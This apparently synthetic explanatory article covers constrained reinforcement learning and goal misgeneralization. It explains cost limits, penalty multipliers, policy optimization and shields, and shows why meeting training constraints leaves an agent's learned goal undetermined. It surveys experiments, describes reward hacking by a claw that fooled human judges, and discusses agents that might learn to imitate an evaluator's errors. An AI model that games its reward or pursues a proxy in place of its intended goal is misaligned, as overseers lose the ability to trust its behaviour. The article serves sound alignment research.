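# How an agent can satisfy every training constraint and still learn the wrong goal

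## Constrained reinforcement learning and goal misgeneralization

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot, or a real vehicle. After each action it receives a numerical reward, which its designers set up to be high when the agent does what they intend. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measured harm, such as collisions, under a limit while it learns.

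An agent can meet that demand and still go wrong in a way the limit does not cover. In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns from a correct reward and does well in training, but in new conditions it skilfully pursues something other than the goal the reward specified. How this problem relates to constrained reinforcement learning depends on exactly what a safety limit covers.

### Reward, policy and return

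The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, such as the positions of a robot and everything around it. The agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward r. A policy, written π, maps what the agent observes to an action or, more generally, to a probability for each available action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network.

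The return is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it in the usual way, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The quantity to maximize is the expected return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. E is the average over everything left to chance, including the starting state, the environment's response to each action, and any randomness in the policy. Only the randomness in the policy is part of the agent, so J(π) can change when the same agent is placed in an environment with different starting states or physics.

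### Cost limits and the multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 monograph, adds a second signal. Besides the reward, each step produces a cost c, and C(π) stands for the expected discounted total of those costs, just as J(π) does for reward. The learning problem becomes:

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where d is the cost limit. If there are several costs, each has its own limit, and a policy whose costs on the training situations stay within all of them is a constraint-satisfying policy. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, gave simulated robots a task of this form, with reward for collecting green apples and a cost limit to keep them away from red bombs.

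An obvious alternative is to drop the limit and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Achiam and colleagues tried this with a four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, while with a coefficient of 5 it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward.

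The usual remedy is to adjust the penalty during training. The algorithm keeps a multiplier λ, never below zero, and works with the expression

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

While λ stays fixed, λd is a constant, so maximizing L over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The algorithm improves the policy against this penalized reward, then changes the multiplier by the rule

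λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d))

where α is a small step size. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds its limit and falls while the agent has room to spare.

Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the price of violating the constraint. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route with a return of 10 and an expected cost of 4, or a slow route with a return of 6 and an expected cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 2. After the penalty, the routes are worth 10 − 4λ and 6 − λ, so the fast route is better when λ is below 4/3 and the slow one is better when λ is above it. The robot does best by mixing the two. If it takes the fast route a third of the time, its expected cost is exactly 2 and its return is about 7.3. At this optimum λ is 4/3, which is also the extra return the robot could get if the limit were one unit higher. Altman's theory allows for such solutions, since the best policy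 in a CMDP may have to be a random mixture. The robot therefore meets the limit of 2 on average, while a third of its trips use a route with an expected cost of 4.

### How strong a guarantee can be

A limit of this kind applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still fail whenever a rare condition occurs. Suppose a vehicle meets fog in one episode out of a hundred, collides once in every foggy episode and never collides otherwise. It averages 0.01 collisions per episode, which satisfies a limit of 0.01. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, criticize the CMDP for this reason. Their stricter version applies the limit to the expected future cost from every state and action that the policy can reach, however rarely, so the vehicle would violate it. But even the stricter limit covers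 only what the policy can reach in the environment where the agent learns, and not states that never arise there.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Besides setting limits in expectation, designers can cap the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. This probability can never exceed the expected number of unsafe states, so holding the expected number to 0.01 also holds the probability to 0.01. Capping the probability at 0.01 does not hold the expected number to 0.01, because the one bad episode in a hundred might contain fifty unsafe steps. The strictest formulations require the agent to stay within its limit with probability one, in some versions at every step. Wachi and colleagues note that agents under such constraints usually earn less reward.

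Some algorithms are designed to make only the finished policy safe and just encourage safety during training, while others are designed to keep the agent safe throughout training. For a robot that learns in the physical world, this difference may matter more than the choice of formula.

### Where the constraint acts

An adjustable penalty acts on the reward signal. Any guarantee it has holds in expectation, over the training situations, once learning has converged. Until then, the multiplier that sets the penalty is still adjusting to the agent's behavior. The four-legged robot that Achiam and colleagues trained this way roughly kept its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 iterations, and then its violations grew faster than the penalty could adjust. Starting with a very high multiplier prevented violations in their simplest environments, but it could reduce the return substantially.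 Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical safety guarantee for the versions that most public software libraries include, though they credit several later related methods with one at convergence.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues proposed instead, restricts the policy update. Each learning step replaces the current policy with a nearby one, where "nearby" means that the action probabilities differ, on average over the states that the current policy visits, by at most a small amount δ (the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Within that neighbourhood CPO looks for the policy with the best estimated return among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. Both estimates come from data that the old policy collected, so the new policy π′ can overshoot. Achiam and colleagues prove a ceiling on the overshoot:

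C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action before the old policy takes over again. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the added term is about 1,400 times ε, so the bound is very loose. The algorithm did far better than this in the experiments, and in the simplest environments its costs tracked the limit almost exactly. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the result as a bound on worst-case constraint violation at each update. "Worst-case" here refers to the error in a single update. The bound applies at every step of learning, not only at the end, but the bounded quantity is still an expected cost over the situations of training. The bound also assumes an idealized update that the working algorithm only approximates, which may be why Wachi and colleagues list no safety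 guarantee for CPO either.

A run-time filter, or shield, sits between the policy and the environment and blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced a version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that has the strongest guarantee of the three. If the simplified model of the environment used to compute the shield is correct, no violation ever occurs, during learning or afterwards, whatever the policy selects. Where some risk is unavoidable, designers may want a shield that keeps the probability of disaster below a chosen limit, which is harder. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard probabilistic shields do not guarantee any such limit, and prove that no shield can both guarantee it and never interfere with a safe policy.

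A penalty and a restricted update both change the policy, but a shield may leave the policy's dangerous tendencies in place. Alshiekh and colleagues say their shield must stay on after training because nothing ensures that the trained policy avoids unsafe actions. In one variant, the agent receives the reward for the safe replacement action as though it had chosen that action itself, so it never has to learn to avoid the unsafe one. Such an agent's spotless record shows that the shield works but is hardly any evidence that the policy is safe without it.

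### Distribution shift and two ways to fail

The training distribution is the mix of situations the agent meets while it learns, and the deployment distribution is the mix it meets in use. Any difference between them is a distribution shift. For example, objects may be in new places, sensors may produce different images, episodes may run longer, or the environment may respond differently to the same action. Expected cost depends on the distribution over which it is calculated, and every learning guarantee above limits it only for the training distribution.

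In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which the only source of reward was a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

The intended goal, which the training reward correctly expressed, was to get the coin. The agent behaved as if it had a proxy goal of reaching the right-hand end, which calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour once the coin moves. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) informally distinguishes capability misgeneralization from goal misgeneralization. In capability misgeneralization, the policy acts incompetently in the new conditions,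 as it would if the game agent got stuck or fell to its death. In goal misgeneralization, its behaviour competently advances the wrong goal.

Researchers can't read a goal directly off a neural network, so they define goal misgeneralization by the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of what the agent does after the shift, one in which it maximizes some reward function and one in which it follows a mechanical rule with no goal. They count the case as goal misgeneralization if the goal-directed explanation makes the observed behaviour more probable and the agent earns little of the intended reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to perform the task well. Without that capability, the paper classes the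 case as a capability failure. An agent that ran right because it could no longer make out coins might therefore count under the first definition but not the second. Neither definition requires the agent to represent its goal internally. In this usage, an agent "has" a goal if its behaviour in some setting amounts to doing a particular task well.

Langosco and colleagues argue that a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent can cause only accidents. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds and a separate learned estimate of reward. Improving the world model would probably reduce the agent's capability failures, but if the reward estimate is skewed, it could also make goal misgeneralization worse, since the agent would plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

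### A wrong reward is a different fault

Both failures differ from reward misspecification, in which the reward departs from what the designers want. Ngo and colleagues cite a simulated claw trained on human feedback to grasp a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it was grasping, and the human judges rewarded it. Gaining high reward through such a flaw is called reward hacking. One can tell the faults apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. The hovering claw scores well, so the reward is at fault, whereas the agent that runs past the coin scores nothing, so it learned something else from a correct reward. A cost can also be misspecified, for example if it counts collisions with walls but not with people.

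Kushwaha and colleagues treat reward specification and alignment as complementary to safe reinforcement learning, and suggest that designers could combine learned reward shaping with constraints to obtain agents that seek the correct objective and stay safe. Goal misgeneralization casts doubt on whether such agents would seek the correct objective, because a correct reward does not ensure that the agent will pursue what the reward specifies. Suppose the reward expresses the intended goal, the cost counts every event the designers mean to prevent, and the agent stays within its cost limit throughout training. The designers then know how much measured harm the agent caused, on average, in the situations it met. What can they infer from that about the goal it has learned, and so about what it will do in situations it has not met?

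## Why meeting every training constraint leaves the goal undetermined

If an agent stays within its cost limit throughout training, its designers can rule out every policy that would have caused too much harm in the training situations. They still can't distinguish between two policies that would have behaved identically there, even if one seeks the intended goal and the other a proxy. Adding constraints doesn't help, because designers calculate every cost from the agent's behavior, which would have been the same under both policies. In practice, the two goals may require different behavior in a few training situations. The agent can still learn the proxy if those situations are rare and training stops slightly short of the best possible return.

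### Policies that act alike in training

Each episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Under a policy π, the probability of a given trajectory is

P(trajectory) = ρ(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · T(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

Here ρ(s₀) is the probability that a training episode starts in state s₀, and T(s₁|s₀,a₀) is the probability that the environment moves from s₀ to s₁ after action a₀. Only the π factors depend on the agent.

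Two policies, π₁ and π₂, can choose actions with the same probabilities in every state that π₁ reaches in training and still differ in any way in all other states. Both begin training episodes from the same distribution of starting states and act alike there. The environment responds to the same actions in the same way, so both reach the same distribution of second states, where they again act alike. Repeating this step to the end of the episode shows that, in training, every trajectory is equally probable under both policies.

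The equalities follow at once. Expected return is an average over trajectories, so J(π₁) = J(π₂). Expected cost is too, so C(π₁) = C(π₂) whatever the cost counts. The penalized objective L combines these two averages, and it is therefore equal at every multiplier λ:

L(π₁, λ) = L(π₂, λ)

Raising the penalty cannot favour either policy. Neither can adding a hundred more cost functions, because π₁ and π₂ would score the same on each one, so if π₁ meets every limit, π₂ does too.

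Stricter constraints don't distinguish π₁ from π₂ either. When total cost must stay within its limit with probability one, Wachi and colleagues measure a policy's violation as the probability that it exceeds the limit. That probability is a sum over trajectories, so π₁ and π₂ have the same violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a single formulation that covers limits on expected cost, the probability of leaving a safe set, and percentile risk (how bad the worst few percent of episodes are). All of these depend only on how probable each trajectory is.

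Policies with different goals can score the same in training, so something other than the score must determine which one training produces, such as the network's design or its starting weights. Meeting the constraints is therefore no evidence about which goal the policy learned.

How far training leaves the goal undetermined depends on which states count as reached. Agents explore, especially early on, so they visit states that the finished policy never enters. The rewards and costs in those states could separate policies that can't be told apart on the finished policy's own trajectories, but whether they do depends on whether the algorithm still uses that experience. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates this with a small maze. At the start the agent receives a green or a purple signal, and it must then travel to the goal of the same colour. Once it has settled on one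 path for each colour, its position reveals which signal it received, so it no longer needs to remember. This habit does no harm until the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slide from one path to the other.

Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns only from the current policy's episodes, could no longer choose the correct goal. Yet the icy maze only pushed them into trajectories that had already been possible in the original maze. Agents trained with DQN, which stores and reuses old experience, coped well with a store of 100,000 steps but got worse with a store of 10,000. Replacing a fifth of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the decline in this maze, though similar noise was not enough in another. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on the same phenomenon, cites five other studies that report it.

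Only the states that still influence learning matter, and that set can shrink as the policy settles. Safety limits may shrink it further. Suau and colleagues recommend broad exploration but point out that agents in safety-critical applications must stay within certain boundaries. A method that keeps the agent safe from the first episode may leave more states unvisited, and more policies that score equally well in training, than one that lets the agent explore freely in a simulator.

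### Goals that call for the same behaviour

Two policies that differ only in unvisited states may still pursue the same goal, since one of them might just be less competent there. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the ambiguity in terms of goals in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The paper is about training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, but this part applies to any training environment. They represent a goal by a utility function, which serves as the reward.

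An environment is ambiguous between the training objective U and another objective Ũ if U and Ũ have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. Ũ diverges substantially from U if, on some distribution, every optimal policy for Ũ does very badly by U. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce an agent that misgeneralizes if the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and if training may produce any agent that acts optimally on the training distributions.

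The proof uses an agent that acts optimally for Ũ on every distribution. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U throughout training, so training may produce it. Because of the divergence, there is a new distribution on which it performs very badly under U. It is still skilled there, since it still acts optimally for Ũ.

This proof assumes only that every policy that is optimal for the proxy in training is also optimal for the intended goal. The definition also includes the reverse, but the proof does not use it. Friedl and colleagues do not consider cost limits, but their proof still works if "optimal" means best among the policies that stay within every limit.

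A constraint can even create ambiguity about the goal. Suppose a delivery robot's parcels are nearly always at the loading dock, and the only exceptions in training are across a road it must never cross. Without the constraint, a robot that fetches parcels would earn more reward than one that just drives to the dock. With it, neither can reach the parcels across the road, so driving to the dock earns as much as anything else the robot is allowed to do, and training can no longer distinguish the two goals. They lead to different behavior if parcels later appear elsewhere in the warehouse, where the robot is allowed to go.

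Some ambiguity about the reward function is harmless. For example, if one reward function is exactly double another, no behaviour can distinguish them, and the difference doesn't matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies how to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, and groups together the reward functions that the behaviour cannot distinguish. According to the paper, someone who wants the reward only to compute an optimal policy can accept any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

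### When a few training situations tell the goals apart

Exact ambiguity fails if training includes even one situation that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse what happens when such situations occur in training but are rare. They divide an environment into levels, each a complete situation, such as one maze with its walls, starting point and cheese. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing, by a margin m, if some policy optimal for the proxy falls more than m short of the best return on the intended goal.

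If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, one corner-seeking route may collect it and another equally short one may miss it. The level counts as distinguishing if the second route loses enough return, even though a particular corner-seeker might take the first, because only one such route has to lose that much.

In a proxy-distinguishing shift, distinguishing levels have probability α in training and a larger probability β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. (Here α is a probability rather than a step size.) The worrying case has α close to 0 and β close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also allow for imperfect training, by supposing that it may deliver any policy whose expected training return is within some tolerance ε of the best. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their Theorem 1 is as follows. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that

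- is within ε of the best training return on the intended goal,
- is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and
- falls more than βm short of the best deployment return on the intended goal.

To prove it, they construct the policy level by level. In each non-distinguishing level it does whatever is optimal for the proxy, which is optimal for the intended goal as well, so it loses nothing. In each distinguishing level it follows one of the proxy-optimal policies that fall short by more than m. The policy can do this because it observes which level it is in. A single level can cost it at most the whole return, which is 1, so

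shortfall in training ≤ α · 1 ≤ ε

shortfall in deployment > β · m

When α is zero, distinguishing levels never occur in training, and the theorem holds even for ε = 0, so perfect optimization does not exclude the proxy. When α is small but positive, the proxy remains possible only because training averages over levels and accepts an average slightly below the optimum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an idealized method that instead scores each policy on its worst levels does not have this weakness.

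The theorem concerns return and leaves out costs, but the same reasoning extends to them. Let c_max be the largest cost that one episode can incur. Compare the best policy for the intended goal that respects the limit with a proxy-pursuing policy that has the same cost in non-distinguishing levels. However badly the proxy-pursuing policy behaves in distinguishing levels, these make up only a fraction α of training, so

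C(proxy) ≤ C(intended) + α · c_max

The policy that pursues the proxy therefore stays within the limit whenever the slack, d − C(intended), is at least α · c_max. In deployment, the same bad behaviour can add as much as β · c_max.

An adjustable multiplier λ does not change this. Given the bounds on return and cost, the proxy-pursuing policy's penalized objective is at most α(1 + λ · c_max) lower than the intended policy's. A large λ could make this gap significant even when α is small, but if the constraint stays slack, λ drops to zero and removes the penalty. A constraint without slack can exclude the proxy, but only if pursuing the proxy incurs more of the harm that the cost measures, and an agent that goes safely to the wrong place does not incur more of it.

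### A maze with cheese and hazards

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. Entering a hazard ends the episode and incurs a cost of 1, which is counted separately from the reward. The constraint limits the expected cost to 0.05 per episode. The training method leaves a little randomness in every policy, and in 2% of episodes a random step takes the agent into a hazard, wherever it is heading. Without discounting, the best expected return that training can produce is therefore 0.98, and the expected cost is 0.02, well below the limit.

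Consider one policy that seeks the cheese and another that ignores the cheese and seeks the top-left corner. If the cheese is in that corner in every training maze, both policies score 0.98 at a cost of 0.02, so no limit or multiplier can separate them.

In deployment, the cheese is away from the corner, and off the route to it, in 90% of mazes. The cheese-seeker still scores 0.98. The corner-seeker can succeed only in the other 10%, so it scores 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098. Both still enter hazards in 2% of episodes, so a monitor that tracks only hazard entries detects no change.

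Now suppose the cheese had also moved in 1% of training mazes. The corner-seeker would score 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702 in training, 0.0098 less than the cheese-seeker. If training may stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best return, it may stop at the corner-seeker. In the theorem's terms, α is 0.01 and ε is 0.02.

| Mazes | Return of cheese-seeker | Return of corner-seeker | Hazard entries per episode (either policy) |
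|---|---|---|---|
| Training, cheese always in the corner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Training, cheese moved in 1% of mazes | 0.98 | 0.9702 | 0.02 |
| Deployment, cheese moved in 90% of mazes | 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.02 |
| The same deployment mazes with an exact shield | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |

In the last row, the shield replaces every random step that would have led into a hazard, so hazard entries fall to zero and both policies improve slightly. The corner-seeker still misses the cheese in nine mazes out of ten, because walking to an empty corner is safe.

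So far the agent's goal has gone wrong and its safety has held. But the agent's safe behaviour can itself rest on a proxy. Consider a policy that seeks the cheese but avoids only the hazard locations it remembers from training, and that walks into a hazard whenever they have moved. If hazards move in 1% of training mazes, its expected cost is

0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0298

which is still under the limit. The slack of 0.03 has absorbed an extra cost of about 0.01, as the inequality for costs allows. If hazards move in 90% of deployment mazes, the cost becomes

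0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.902

or about eighteen times the limit. An exact shield would prevent these entries too, provided that its model includes the new hazard locations.

### Possibility and likelihood

These results show that a policy that pursues a proxy can meet every training constraint, but they don't show that training is likely to find one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say explicitly that they describe what is possible and do not model inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some solutions over others that score equally well. The equal-trajectories argument also covers policies that are faultless in training and then walk in circles at the first unfamiliar wall, and hardly anyone would expect such a policy on those grounds alone. The argument also gives no more reason to expect a policy that seeks the corner than one that seeks the cheese.

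The exact case does show that a clean training record is weak evidence about the goal. If each trajectory is equally probable under two policies, observing those trajectories cannot change the odds between them. A designer who thought beforehand that a cheese-seeker was three times as likely as a corner-seeker should think the same after a million safe and successful episodes with the cheese in the corner.

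Experiments suggest that the possibility is real, and that the tolerance of ordinary training can be quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on mazes like the example, with cheese in the top-left corner except in a chosen share of levels. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. The threshold was also about 10% in a game about collecting keys to open chests, but only about 1% in a maze where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. In that maze, substantially longer training made the agents slightly more robust. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in a version of their coin game, so the share needed varies between environments.

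Which goal an agent learns therefore depends on the particular training set-up. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from how it was trained. The study covers over 100 training pipelines and tests the agents from each in over 250 such environments. Its stated motivation is that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's final behaviour.

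The approximate case also gives designers more evidence than the exact one about which goal the agent learned. If the cheese is moved in 1% of training mazes, about ten in a thousand episodes distinguish the two goals. In those ten, a cheese-seeker almost always succeeds and a corner-seeker always fails. Averaging over all thousand episodes nearly hides this difference, but designers who inspected the ten would quickly find out which policy they had.

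For the same reason, a constraint can exclude the proxy if the two goals lead to different costs in situations the agent meets. Suppose the designers add a cost of 1 for reaching the corner while the cheese is elsewhere. In training, the corner-seeker incurs a cost of 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098 per episode, so a limit of 0.005 rules it out. A cheese-seeker that never passes through the corner on its way to cheese elsewhere incurs no cost and stays within the limit.

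Designers who have never thought of the corner could limit the share of episodes that end without the cheese. The cheese-seeker fails in 2% of episodes and the corner-seeker in 2.98%, so a limit of 2.5% would separate them. That limit is equivalent to requiring a return of at least 0.975, so it works by tightening the tolerance. Neither limit helps if the cheese is in the corner in every training maze, because the quantity being limited is then the same for both policies.

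### Would enough constraints fix the goal?

Adding constraints rules out more policies only if the new constraints exclude behaviour that the old ones allowed in the situations the agent meets in training, or if the designers add new situations in which to apply them. Designers could constrain speed, energy use, routes, distance from people and the condition of the parcels, hoping that only an agent with the intended goal could meet every demand. But if two policies produce the same trajectories in training, no number of constraints on those trajectories will separate them.

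*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines which decisions an observer can rule out when an agent enters a new environment. The observer has seen the agent's decisions in training and their results, but not its internal model of the world. The paper assumes that the agent chooses whatever this model predicts will bring the most utility, and that the model is right about the effects of every decision in training.

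Bellot and colleagues use the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. In deployment, it must choose for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Two internal models can fit everything the observer has seen and still recommend different treatments for these patients. Bellot and colleagues show that the observer can more easily rule out a decision if the new condition, here the fixed blood pressure, was common in training. Observing the agent in several environments tightens the predictions further, so varied training does narrow what the agent might do. But if the observer knows that some part of the environment will change but not how, no amount of observed behaviour rules out any decision.

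Those results assume that the observer knows the agent's utility. Predictions are looser when the agent has a hidden proxy, as the medical example shows. Utility in that example ranges from 0 to 1, and the observer calculates the lowest possible value of the agent's preference for one treatment over the other. The observer can rule out the other treatment only if this value is above zero. When the utility is known, the value is −0.4 for one order of the treatments and −0.8 for the reverse, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

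Suppose instead that the AI has its own notion of health, which counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the real marker does. The values fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If we know nothing about how the AI's notion relates to the real marker, both values fall to −1 and the observed behaviour is no guide.

Friedl and colleagues point out that this analysis covers only proxies that remain statistically related to the true goal when conditions change. The medical example, for instance, assumes that the 90% figure holds at every level of blood pressure. The analysis doesn't cover "go to the corner", because moving the cheese removes that proxy's relationship to the true goal.

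Designers might instead enforce their constraints in every situation, including unfamiliar ones, as an exact shield would. This rules out far more behaviour, but the agent could still learn any goal that it can pursue without breaking a constraint. To exclude the corner-seeker, for example, the designers would have to forbid walking to an empty corner while there is cheese elsewhere. They would then have to forbid every other safe but useless behaviour in any maze. Such constraints would amount to a description of the intended behaviour in every situation, and designers who could write that description would hardly need the agent to learn the goal.

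For some goals, training cannot include the revealing situations with correct feedback. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that uses a human engineer's labels to learn to judge whether code is correct. Every label in training is right. The agent might learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would say. The two goals differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the engineer would therefore mislabel.

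They prove that perfect feedback in training does not determine which goal the agent learns. If the evaluator makes mistakes on some distribution outside training, and the training method has no bias toward any of the agents that do equally well in training, the method may produce the agent that imitates the evaluator. In the maze, the designers could separate the two goals by moving the cheese. To do the same with subtly flawed code, the engineer would need a better way of checking it. Adding code that the engineer judges correctly, or constraints on how the agent answers questions about it, leaves both goals consistent with everything in training.

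## Experiments in which agents kept their skills and pursued the wrong goal

Ordinary training sometimes produces an agent that pursues a proxy goal. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues reported what they called the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, and Shah and colleagues added other kinds of cases. In most of these experiments, the researchers trained an agent on a correct reward, changed one feature of its environment and observed what it did without further training. None of the experiments imposed a formal cost limit, but several gave the agent something to avoid, such as enemies or penalties, so they also show how pursuing the wrong goal can affect cautious behaviour.

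### Video games with the target moved

Langosco and colleagues used Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that generate new levels automatically. Their agents saw only the screen and usually trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels. With that much variety, an agent can't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves.

In CoinRun, the coin game described earlier, the agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles. After the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still dodged the enemies on its way to the right end. It had learned this skill from the reward alone, because an agent that dies never gets the coin.

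The protective behaviour therefore persisted when the agent pursued the wrong goal, but this was an easy test of it because the researchers moved the coin and left the enemies unchanged. They also counted deaths only in the kind of level the agent had trained on, so the evidence for safe play in the altered levels is their description and videos, not a death rate.

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so both teams checked how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the visible coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced it slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the network's starting weights. Their agents earned nearly the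 same reward whether the coin was visible or not, so the coin had hardly any influence on them.

In the maze experiment, which had the same structure, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When it later appeared in random places, the agent still walked to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later saw the same failure in their own grid mazes, so it doesn't depend on Procgen. These mazes contain no hazards, so they don't test whether an agent is cautious.

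In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest it opens uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good policy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the icons at the top of the screen that showed the keys it already held.

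Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The agent needs keys to get the reward, whereas the cheese merely happened to be in the corner of the maze. An agent can thus adopt a useful step as a proxy goal and keep pursuing it after it stops being useful. This game also has nothing for the agent to avoid.

### The yellow gem and the red line

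In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. They then tested it in mazes that had a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. They describe its goal as reaching the yellow object.

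The training reward fits "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing" equally well, so this was a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines. The paper calls the result goal misgeneralization on the assumption that they did.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result by training more than 1,000 agents. They noticed that the original test favoured the gem because the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference and used small five-by-five mazes, which cut a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes.

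Most of the first 100 agents, which differed only in their random seed, strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line.

The likely reason is that the agent receives colour as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that some agents learned to find the yellow line mainly in the red grid and others mainly in the green one. An agent that relies on the red grid would detect a yellow gem but miss a green line. Further tests on plain black backgrounds supported this, although an agent's preference between red and green lines explained only a little over half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

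The grid an agent relied on was arbitrary, and retraining with a different seed could change it. In a batch of 512 agents that had all learned to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and it was still highly skilled. So although "reach yellow objects" accurately described what one agent did in one test, it did not reliably predict what that agent would do in a slightly different test, or what another agent trained the same way would do.

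### Agents with something to avoid

Shah and colleagues included penalties in two of their environments. In Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

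The researchers trained some agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested them on 200-step episodes. During testing, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless. They kept collecting shields, so they gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to remove the problem, because those agents had encountered situations without monsters.

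The paper describes the learned goal as "collect apples and shields", whereas the intended goal was to collect apples and avoid monsters. This is a matter of degree, since the agents ate some apples and did not take every shield they could. But they kept collecting shields when monsters were no longer a danger, which wasted time.

The loss of 1 per attack works like the fixed penalty described earlier, with a coefficient of 1. If the designers had instead set a limit on the number of attacks, no more attacks could have counted toward it once the monsters were gone. The agent's safety record would then have looked perfect while it neglected the apples, and only the return would have revealed the problem.

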